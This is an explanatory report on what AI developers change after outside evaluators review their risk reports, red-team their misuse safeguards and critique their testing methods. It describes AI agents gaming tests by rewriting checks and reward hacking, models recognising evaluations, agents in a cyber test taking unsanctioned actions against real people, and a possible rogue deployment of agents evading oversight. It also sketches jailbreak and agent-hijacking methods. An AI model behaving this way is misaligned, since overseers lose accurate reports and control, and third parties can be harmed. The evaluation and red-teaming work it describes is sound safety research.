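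METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to stop. METR expected the risk to grow over the following months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

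Starting from the same questions has a clear advantage over reviewing a developer's own report, because it let METR choose which danger to examine. When a company writes its own case, it decides which dangers to discuss, and reviewers may spend all their time on those. METR also assessed each company as a whole, so it could repeat the exercise regularly without waiting for a model release.

The disadvantage is that four companies had to agree to take part, and METR made this easy by letting them withdraw silently and by not inviting comparisons. Asking every company the same questions is much less useful without comparisons. If one company had much weaker monitoring than the other three, readers of the public report would struggle to tell which.

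In its opening statement on redactions, METR said that, except where it indicated otherwise in the report, no company had redacted further information important to the report's conclusions. Companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the material highly relevant to the risk. METR acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement, and that several interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

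The companies saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. After they commented, METR made minor corrections and added some information. One reader of METR's summary said "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right while participation is voluntary, and it explains most of the concessions.

### SecureBio and the chapter on weapons

SecureBio, a specialist organisation, reviewed the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It worked under the narrowest of Anthropic's three sets of terms, which require Anthropic's approval before SecureBio publishes.

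Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, which counts in its favour. An outside biologist could help judge how much harm the gap might have allowed and whether the people who designed the safeguards had missed similar gaps elsewhere.

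SecureBio's review does not appear to be public, so it is impossible to say what SecureBio concluded or whether Anthropic learned anything from it. But SecureBio has published its general rules, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, the association whose independence rules Bak-Coleman criticised.

SecureBio says it asks for versions of a model as close as possible to the public release, and for versions without safety filters. It discloses what access it had and whether that was enough. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses the funding. It controls its own methods and analysis.

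SecureBio's position on redactions is stricter than anything in METR's agreements for the reviews. Developers can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio also withholds anything that could help someone do harm, and says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody can quote its findings out of context.

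These principles are hard to reconcile with terms that let Anthropic refuse publication altogether. There may be no formal conflict, since SecureBio's rules apply to its "model assessments" and it may not regard a review of a chapter as one. But a developer that can block a whole review has no need to redact the unfavourable parts, so SecureBio's promise protects readers very little in this case.

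SecureBio also limits what developers can learn from it. It keeps some test questions private, doesn't give companies the answers to its other private tests, and reports only overall scores so that they can't train their models on particular tasks. A company would fix its model's weaknesses faster if it knew which questions the model got wrong, but its results on the next test would then mean much less.

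### What changed from one round to the next

Anthropic's correction about training pressure is the clearest case of a developer learning from a review. METR recorded what Anthropic first believed, what METR asked, what Anthropic then found, and the resulting change to the report. Before the review came out, Anthropic's system card for a newer model, Haiku 4.5, also included some information on how the company had dealt with this pressure.

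Changes between reports are harder to attribute to outside reviewers. METR complained in May that Anthropic had ignored the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before automating it. By August that acceleration was central to Anthropic's account, and METR had more evidence than a survey to review. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI R&D since the previous risk report. These changes would be expected if Anthropic had taken METR's advice, but its models were also improving quickly, so it might have had to address the question anyway.

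The misalignment chapter has a similar history. After the pilot, METR recommended testing monitors against known bad behaviour and warned that models might recognise tests. In August Anthropic included a section on how it evaluates its automated monitoring, and listed among the chapter's limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. It also acknowledged that models might have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, which is close to METR's main disagreement in 2025. The chapter overlaps considerably with METR's feedback, but other researchers were raising the same concerns, so METR doesn't deserve all the credit.

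Outside review also became more formal after the pilot. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic wrote into version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would publish risk reports every three to six months and "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of them. That wording commits the company to very little, a point Mowshowitz makes about the policy in general. Still, METR had reviewed parts of both the February and August reports by November.

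METR also went from one structured interview in the pilot to about 15 in the autumn of 2026, and from asking Anthropic to confirm assumptions to analysing Anthropic's data itself. Its reviews now open with a statement about redactions. In the pilot, METR mostly commented on what Anthropic had removed from its own report, but the later statements also cover what the developer could remove from METR's review.

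During the pilot, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors with examples of bad behaviour it had collected, but dropped the idea after Anthropic's researchers helped it see that the examples didn't match what the monitors were meant to detect. In the autumn, METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. If so, the assessment changed METR's view of how fast AI was progressing, and much of what persuaded it is still confidential.

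Many of METR's other suggestions have no publicly known outcome. During the pilot, for example, METR proposed that Anthropic explore removing discussions of how an AI might scheme against people from its training data, and that it make more predictions about how its models would perform. Neither organisation has published a list of which recommendations Anthropic adopted, rejected or postponed. Even less is public about what followed the Frontier Risk Report. Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report from METR, and there is no public account of anything they changed after reading it.

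## What do developers change after outside experts test their safeguards and methods?

Developers have published more about how they respond to outsiders in two other kinds of joint work, safeguard testing and method review. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described what they had changed after UK AISI and CAISI attacked their models' safeguards against misuse. In August 2025 OpenAI listed which recommendations it took from outside reviewers of its method for estimating how dangerous gpt-oss could become.

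Developers can respond to outside testing at three levels. Suppose a tester finds a wording that gets a harmful request past a filter. If the developer blocks that wording, it has fixed one system. If it adds similar tricks to the tests it runs on its filters, it has changed its method and may catch flaws that nobody has reported. If it still runs those tests two models later, the change has lasted. Fixes to a single system are the easiest to document, but they probably matter least in the long run because developers replace their models often.

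### Attack, repair and attack again

CAISI signed agreements with both companies in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST, its parent agency, said the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Early joint tests, such as the one in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, each examined a single model before its release, but the work became more continuous in 2025.

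UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It carried on through the launches of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on the user's behalf, in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- helpful-only versions of its models
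- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor for danger
- test set-ups with some defences switched off, so that the team could probe the others separately

OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. All this made the testers much more efficient than a real attacker. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning may see why an attempt failed and adjust the next one, but a real attacker learns only that it failed.

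Anthropic gave both institutes similar help in testing its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to catch attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers several versions of the system, from an unprotected model to one with all its safeguards. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They also had documents on the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores as they worked. In January 2026, most outside evaluators still had far less access than this.

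UK AISI attacked an OpenAI prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test set-ups in response to UK AISI's findings. Anthropic reports daily contact with the institutes during critical phases.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes in the product, some to fixes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. It doesn't say how many reports led to each kind of fix, how long the fixes took, or whether any flaws remained unfixed.

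There is one published figure for how quickly a developer fixed a problem that outside testers found. In July 2025 CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought other protections in the product made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

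The fix was fast, but any software company would treat such a flaw as urgent. The case is also the clearest example of a fix to one system. Besides finding the two bugs, CAISI contributed the idea that harmless-looking software flaws can become dangerous when an attacker can also manipulate the AI, which took people who knew both software security and AI to see. OpenAI acknowledges that this combination will require new security practices, but it doesn't describe any that it adopted as a result.

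### When a patch isn't enough

Anthropic describes a clearer change of method. Government testers developed a universal jailbreak (a general technique for getting round a model's safety rules) that the company's standard detection missed. Anthropic says it decided to "fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to deal with the whole class of weakness, rather than patch this one technique. The testers also found ways to mislead the classifiers or disguise a harmful request, which led to patches and better detection.

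The redesign matters more than the patches because it should also stop attacks that the testers never tried. Anthropic has not disclosed what the new design was, when it came into use, how it performed when the institutes attacked it again, or how many vulnerabilities and fixes there were. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a precise description would help attackers, but the number of fixes or the result of a retest would reveal little they could use.

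OpenAI may have changed its method too. It used a set of universal jailbreaks from UK AISI both to improve its monitoring and to measure it. This is a change of method if OpenAI now runs the set on every new version as a permanent test, rather than having used it once to make a large batch of fixes. OpenAI also says that its safeguards for agents draw on lessons from earlier work on biological misuse, including UK AISI's testing, which suggests that some of the lessons reached other teams.

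OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger over the course of the collaboration, which is the best evidence that the repairs worked. Towards the end, finding an attack that evaded the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. The testers could ignore the alarms because bans were disabled, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

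Both detailed accounts come from the companies, and the institutes added very little. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led the companies to make "concrete security improvements", then refers readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. The institutes were presumably content with the companies' descriptions, but they have not published their own list of the improvements. UK AISI later said that its biosecurity work with the two companies had found dozens of vulnerabilities, but did not say how many the companies had fixed.

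Testing a safeguard thoroughly also doesn't ensure that the company uses it everywhere. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms was open for part of the time the institutes were helping to strengthen the company's classifiers, and nobody needed a jailbreak to get through it. Outsiders can find this type of gap if they test the whole product, as UK AISI did at OpenAI. It found set-ups in which harmful material could pass in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration in response.

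### Did the improvements last?

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives some reason to think that safeguards improved from one model to the next. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the institute's testers used to find a universal jailbreak within minutes but now need longer. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied between companies, as UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) also notes.

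This is consistent with repairs carrying over into later models, but it can't show whose work was responsible, because the companies were also testing their own safeguards throughout. OpenAI alone reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards, by its own staff and various outside partners. The institutes' work would be easier to credit if a test showed that an attack from 2025 failed against a 2026 model because of the change that attack had prompted, but neither company has published such a test.

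The results from 2026 are mixed. In February UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May The Star reported that UK AISI's red team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The May result suggests that a developer can strengthen its defences against one danger and remain fairly exposed to another. It doesn't mean that the earlier repairs had failed, because the 2025 work with OpenAI concerned biological misuse.

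SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is closer to the subject of the 2025 work. The OpenAI model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models on the same test refuse over 90 per cent. The best models' scores reflect both the model's own refusals and outer filters. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran without OpenAI's outer filters, its score would not measure the part that UK AISI had worked on, and so would not be evidence against lasting improvement.

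NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It credits CAISI's agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but doesn't name any of them. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the work on Anthropic's classifiers therefore remain the main public evidence of what developers change after CAISI tests their systems. In those cases, developers made fixes and changed at least one method, but it is still unknown whether the changes have lasted.

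### What the institutes learned

UK AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand AI's risks and to help companies secure their systems. To understand the risks, governments need information that they would struggle to get any other way. An official can read in a system card that a company filters dangerous requests, but UK AISI's testers have seen how the filters work, where they break and how much effort it takes to break them.

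CAISI shares some of what it learns within the American government. According to NIST, evaluators from several agencies may take part in its tests and give feedback through a taskforce of AI and national security specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so a company can learn whether its safeguards hold against methods that officials couldn't describe in public, though it may not learn exactly what the methods were.

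The testers also gained skill. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that the testers had built a system for improving attacks automatically, and had used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The technique that UK AISI announced in February 2026 does something very similar, and the two may well be connected. If so, testing Anthropic's private safeguards helped to produce a method that can be used to test any developer's safeguards.

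Both institutes have since extended their work to more developers. UK AISI expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a new collaboration with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards. On the same day, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In July UK AISI published early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, the kind of work David Rein did at Anthropic.

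Neither institute has published a case in which a weakness found at one developer led to a repair at another. Testers who have broken one company's filters probably try the same approach on the next company's, but confidentiality could easily explain why no such case is public, since naming the second company would reveal that it had the same flaw. General guidance avoids this problem. In October 2026, UK AISI set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. It could use such guidance to share what it learned at Anthropic and OpenAI with companies it has never tested, without revealing either developer's secrets.

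UK AISI has also had to change its own practice. It disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A later analysis examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack. On 1 October the institute described changes it had made to secure its tests and acknowledged that work remained. Developers lend the institutes models with fewer safeguards than the public versions, so they have an interest in how well the institutes contain those models.

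### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss method

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, so it can't patch copies on other people's computers or ban the people using them. It therefore had to estimate before the release how dangerous the model could become if a determined person retrained it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI went about this. They call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who has technical expertise and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. Then they did what this attacker might do to the larger gpt-oss model:

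1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused.
2. They trained one version further in biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, on hacking exercises.
3. They compared the results with other open models and with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High", the danger level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards.

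OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as High if the model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained versions of gpt-oss scored below o3 overall, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This conclusion depends on how well OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be dangerous. If they did it poorly, a real attacker might do better. Few outsiders could repeat the experiment, because the infrastructure and expertise are rare outside the major developers, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI therefore asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and test results from another model that OpenAI had retrained in this way, and they had an hour to question the authors.

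METR (2025) describes a deliberately narrow assignment from OpenAI. Recommendations had to propose either better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities or additional tests, and they had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether it should release the weights. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also invited suggestions for reducing the risk, but the final version did not.

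### Counting the recommendations

OpenAI published its response in the model card for gpt-oss, and METR later published its own tally.

| Whose count | Recommendations | Adopted | High-urgency items adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all reviewers | 22 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
| METR, its own items only | 17 | 8, plus 1 in part | 5 of 6, plus 1 in part |

METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's recommendations. METR counts one recommendation as only partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. The overall totals are harder to reconcile. METR marked six items as high-urgency, and the other reviewers contributed only five if nobody's suggestions overlapped, yet OpenAI counts 12. The model card also lists ten adopted recommendations, not 11. These discrepancies are small, but they show that even an unusually detailed record of which recommendations were adopted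 can be imprecise.

By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven suggestions METR made for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six it made for additional tests.

OpenAI rejected 11 recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting three, all of which reviewers had marked as high-urgency. It says it explained its other decisions too, and METR confirms receiving reasons, but OpenAI has not publicly explained the remaining eight rejections. The three published reasons vary in strength.

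One reviewer wanted OpenAI to use "best-of-N" (having the model make several attempts and keeping the best) in every test. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little benefit from repeating everything. Its cybersecurity results support that, since none of the extra techniques that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points.

Another recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, when deciding whether a model is High. The objection was that the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, answering that it provided a safety signal nothing else did and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Dropping it would have made it much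 harder to argue that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High. OpenAI's reason is sound, but it also had an interest in keeping the test.

In the last of the three suggestions, a reviewer proposed measuring how well someone would do by putting most of their questions to a stronger closed model and turning to gpt-oss only when that model refused. OpenAI replied that the measurement would reveal little because closed models rarely refuse the questions in its tests, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is a good reason not to take the measurement, but OpenAI is also admitting that its tests can't measure a fairly obvious way of misusing an open model.

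### What changed in the method

The most substantial changes were to how OpenAI tested the debugging of laboratory procedures, where the model was furthest from expert level. OpenAI had o3 insert mistakes into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. It also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance, and reran all the models on it. Other changes mainly improved the reporting. For example, OpenAI separated the questions a model refused from those it couldn't answer, and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

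OpenAI also added a new test, TroubleshootingBench. Biologists with PhDs wrote down procedures that they had used and that were not available online, then introduced realistic mistakes. The test has 52 procedures with three questions each, and 12 other experts answered a sample to provide a human baseline. Every model scored below OpenAI's threshold. This strengthens the case for keeping ProtocolQA, because models showed the same weakness on a separate test.

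It is less clear how much of this OpenAI did because of the reviewers. METR lists the extra training data as a response to its advice, while Wallace and colleagues write that they built it because they had found the weakness in their early experiments. Both may be true. A test that needs this many experts would be hard to put together in 14 business days, so OpenAI may have started on it before the reviewers asked for anything.

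Readers can't compare the early draft with the published paper to see what changed, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR's post originally mentioned differences between the two versions in its discussion of OpenAI's criteria for High. METR removed the reference at OpenAI's request and says its conclusions did not change.

Even so, this is good evidence that OpenAI changed its methods after outside review. It altered how it trained and tested the model before deciding on the release, and it said publicly which outside recommendations it had acted on. With the additional training, gpt-oss still failed to match experts at finding errors in procedures, so OpenAI reached the same conclusion with better support for it.

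The new benchmark is the change most likely to last, because OpenAI can run it on any later model. Malicious fine-tuning is mainly useful for open-weight releases, so its future use depends on whether OpenAI makes more of them. In November 2025, OpenAI said it hoped to use similar reviews wherever outsiders can't practically run the tests themselves. In May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which passes on lessons from its work with outside evaluators. Neither the statement nor the playbook is evidence that OpenAI kept the changes to the gpt-oss method in later work.

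METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High was the recommendation most likely to produce a lasting change, but OpenAI adopted it only in part. OpenAI first replied that it reaches these decisions through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Ideally, METR would have developers publish thresholds and keep them unchanged when a new model comes out. Outsiders could then judge each later model by a standard that OpenAI had set before it knew the results.

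## How do shared software and reporting formats carry safety practice?

OpenAI can rerun TroubleshootingBench on each new model, and published software lets other organisations rerun tests in the same way. The main example is Inspect, a free framework for testing language models that UK AISI released in May 2024. Its documentation, *Inspect*, describes ready-made components for writing prompts, giving a model tools, running long conversations and having one model grade another's answers. Evaluators who build tests from these components pick up some of the institute's habits, such as keeping a full record of every run.

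### One small test, part by part

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well an AI agent can repair faulty software. In Inspect, the test would have five main parts.

| Part | What it is | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The whole test, including its questions | 20 small programs, each with one bug and a set of automatic checks that the bug causes to fail |
| Solver | The steps and tools the model uses to reach an answer | An instruction to fix the bug, a command line and a limit of 30 actions |
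| Sandbox | A closed-off environment where the model's commands run | A fresh virtual computer for each program, with no internet connection |
| Scorer | The marking rule | A pass if all the checks succeed |
| Log | The record of the run | Every prompt, command and output, with the model's version, settings and scores |

The agent passes the checks on 16 of the 20 programs, or 80 per cent. But the evaluator reads the log and finds that in five of those 16 cases the agent left the bug in place and rewrote the checks so that they would pass. The evaluator changes the scorer to fail any attempt that alters the checks, and the score drops to 55 per cent.

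This is a made-up case, but METR ran into a similar problem with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated the model's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. (A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability.) People then reviewed the runs and found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. Without those, the estimate was about 6 hours.

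If the evaluator publishes the code, a second organisation can rerun the 20 programs with the same instruction, tools, limits and marking. It also gets the rule about altered checks, even if nobody there had thought of it. If it also has the log, it can mark the original attempts by a different rule without paying to run the model again.

It still has a lot to judge for itself. One of the checks might be wrong, in which case the agent was right to change it and the new rule penalises a good answer. Thirty actions may also be too few. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. The agent may also have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

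Twenty programs is also a very small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar programs, runs from about 34 to 74 per cent, so another model that scored 65 per cent might be no better. The second organisation still has to decide whether small programs with one bug each resemble the software it cares about.

### How Inspect spread

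UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* names Apollo Research and METR among Inspect's users. Apollo dropped its own framework after a three-month trial, saying Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR's Mischa Spiegelmock calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR has built an open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes to Inspect's code.

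METR used to run its tests on its own platform, Vivaria. OpenAI's playbook confirms that METR moved to Inspect, reported the change and retested models on the new set-up. Without the retesting, an effect of the new software could have been mistaken for a change in the models. But METR expanded its set of tasks at the same time, so comparing old and new results can't isolate the software's effect.

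Apollo also switched to Inspect because it had regular access to the people who understood the code best. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research's staff report that they often got good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and that the Inspect team had many features ready by the next morning. Anthropic's trouble installing BIG-bench shows how valuable such help is.

There is less evidence that frontier developers use Inspect. UK AISI mentions companies among the users but names no frontier developer. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests that users would otherwise have to run from unmaintained research code. The maintainers list UK AISI, CAISI, METR and individual researchers as users on the project's funding page, *Inspect Evals*. So the best-documented transfer is from UK AISI to other outside organisations.

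In 2026 UK AISI also published an Engineering Playbook to help new evaluators with what they need besides a framework, including somewhere to run untrusted code, enough computing power and a way to manage their use of companies' models. UK AISI says every serious team builds these from scratch and rarely documents them. The playbook describes how the institute does it and links to the code where available. One part covers auditing researchers' use of models and controlling the cost. Such checks might have alerted METR sooner to its stolen access key.

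UK AISI still maintains Inspect and released *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the code. Public money pays for the institute's part of the work. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, also founded Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools, so UK AISI and Meridian presumably share the maintenance. The maintainers of Inspect Evals have sought money on the charitable funding site Manifund. They write that they work on better practices and tools "when capacity is available".

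Inspect's open licence gives users some protection if its funding ends. OpenAI warned customers in *Evaluate external models* that it would shut its Evals platform on 30 November 2026, so anyone relying on it had to move their tests elsewhere. If UK AISI dropped Inspect, users would keep the code but lose some of the people who answer their questions.

### Petri, from a developer to outsiders

Petri, a tool for testing alignment, moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic released it as free software in October 2025. It tests for behaviour such as deception rather than for ability. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a scenario. An AI model called the auditor acts out the scenario with the model under test, and another called the judge reads the transcript and scores it for misaligned behaviour. In the first trial, Anthropic used 111 instructions on 14 frontier models. Petri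 drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions an early use in a collaboration with OpenAI. According to Anthropic, UK AISI has made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models tend to sabotage AI research. A government institute now partly uses a developer's tool to test for one of the most serious dangers, which is a substantial transfer of safety practice.

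Much of the later work on Petri has gone into making its tests harder for models to recognise as tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added measures for this, along with 70 new scenarios. Version 3 has an add-on called Dish, which can run a test with the model's real standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model. Outsiders need those instructions and that software to get the full benefit, and they may need the developer's help to obtain them.

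With version 3, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that people across the industry would see Petri's results as neutral and credible. Meridian now decides what goes into future versions, but it started from the scenarios and scoring that Anthropic had built. Anthropic paid for the early work through its fellowship programme. It didn't mention funding when it announced the handover, and it is unclear who pays for Petri now.

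The handover leaves Meridian with an important role in both Inspect and Petri. It is also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, with METR, SecureBio, Transluce and others, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). That makes it independent of any single developer, but evaluators would have a serious problem if it ran short of money or people.

OpenAI also asks outside evaluators who test its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. It reasons that a model may fail a long task in a bare test set-up but complete it with software that saves its progress and retries failed steps. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the software condensed earlier material to keep the important parts available.

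### What to report with a score

Outside readers often can't rerun a test because the questions are secret or the model isn't public, so they depend on the report. They can learn very little from a percentage alone, as the example of the 20 programs shows, and several groups spent 2026 trying to agree on what else evaluators should disclose.

The most official attempt comes from a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which the members agree. Most concern how evaluators plan and report a test:

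- state the purpose before starting
- describe the methods well enough for others to repeat them
- match the set-up to the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its usual one
- check the results for mistakes, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- give estimates of uncertainty
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists

The eighth point is to consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work less well in some than in others. Few evaluators would object to any of these points. The harder questions were left unresolved, including what evaluators should keep secret, how flexible a reporting template should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

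In July the network published more practical guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It points evaluators to Inspect as a source of existing tests, tells them to mark every model by the same criteria, and advises them to check automatic marking against human judgement on a representative sample. But it leaves out red-teaming of safeguards, tests of AI agents and tests of how models tend to behave, which have been the subjects of most joint work between developers and outsiders. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

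OpenAI's playbook, published in May, is more useful on agents. It recommends that evaluators state which kind of claim they are making, because each kind needs a different set-up. To measure the most a model can do, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, marking and budget the same for both. To test a safeguard, they should mount the strongest attack within the relevant adversary's means. Reports should describe the set-up and budget, and explain how evaluators checked for problems such as reward hacking, refusals and leaked answers.

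Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows why readers need these details. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly if it thought a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, which is reassuring. But in 52 per cent of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. A report that gave only the scores would have left out this good reason for caution.

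OpenAI has an obvious interest in how outsiders test its models, but much of the playbook's advice would lead evaluators to find more of a model's dangerous abilities, since a weak set-up makes a model look less capable than it is. A larger drawback is that the playbook doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, which several of OpenAI's embedded assessors are now studying.

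In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the country's AI institute recommends that evaluators be open by default, including about any relationship they have with the developer. It advises them to withhold dangerous material, attack techniques that could help criminals, and questions that might end up in training data. It also suggests giving different audiences different amounts of detail. A developer may need a full account of a weakness to fix it, while the public gets a general description.

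Two results may not be comparable even if both reports are complete. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes a group of biological evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, convenes the group with Concordia AI. The document gives the example that a model's score can depend on whether it runs at "high" or "max" reasoning effort, which evaluators don't always report. Reporting the setting would explain why two scores differ, but somebody would still have to compare the tests themselves to establish whether they measure the same ability. The group plans a shared reporting template, but it limits its members to public information, so it can't pass on the unpublished knowledge an evaluator gains inside a developer.

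A shared format also lets outsiders check developers' own reports. STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, developed with experts from government, universities, civil society and frontier AI companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to examine the reports that accompany recent models. Without an agreed list, outsiders are less likely to notice when a developer leaves out an awkward detail.

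### The Delphi study

Evals-Consensus, a loose alliance of people and organisations, tried to find out what the field agrees on. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and reconsider their own. The organisers registered their protocol in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the method to suit the results. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that they sought participants from industry, universities, policy and evaluation practice.

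The project began with a systematic review of existing advice, reported in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). The reviewers acknowledge that they drew on highly cited work and may have under-represented newer or less prominent views. To limit this bias, they had two people review the material at each step and asked outside experts for comments.

By June the alliance had published its first guidance, along with a public statement signed by individuals and organisations in several sectors. The guidance covers how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that lent the project much of one staff member's time, reported mid-year that the Delphi process was complete but the paper on its results was still being written. Until that paper is out, it will be hard to tell how strongly the experts agreed,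 or whether developers and outside evaluators disagreed on particular points.

ALTER (2026) presents its Delphi study as an attempt to make agreement and disagreement among experts easier for others to see, not as the final answer on what evaluations should look like. That seems the right aim, because experts can agree on a practice that doesn't work, and a Delphi study can't show whether it does.

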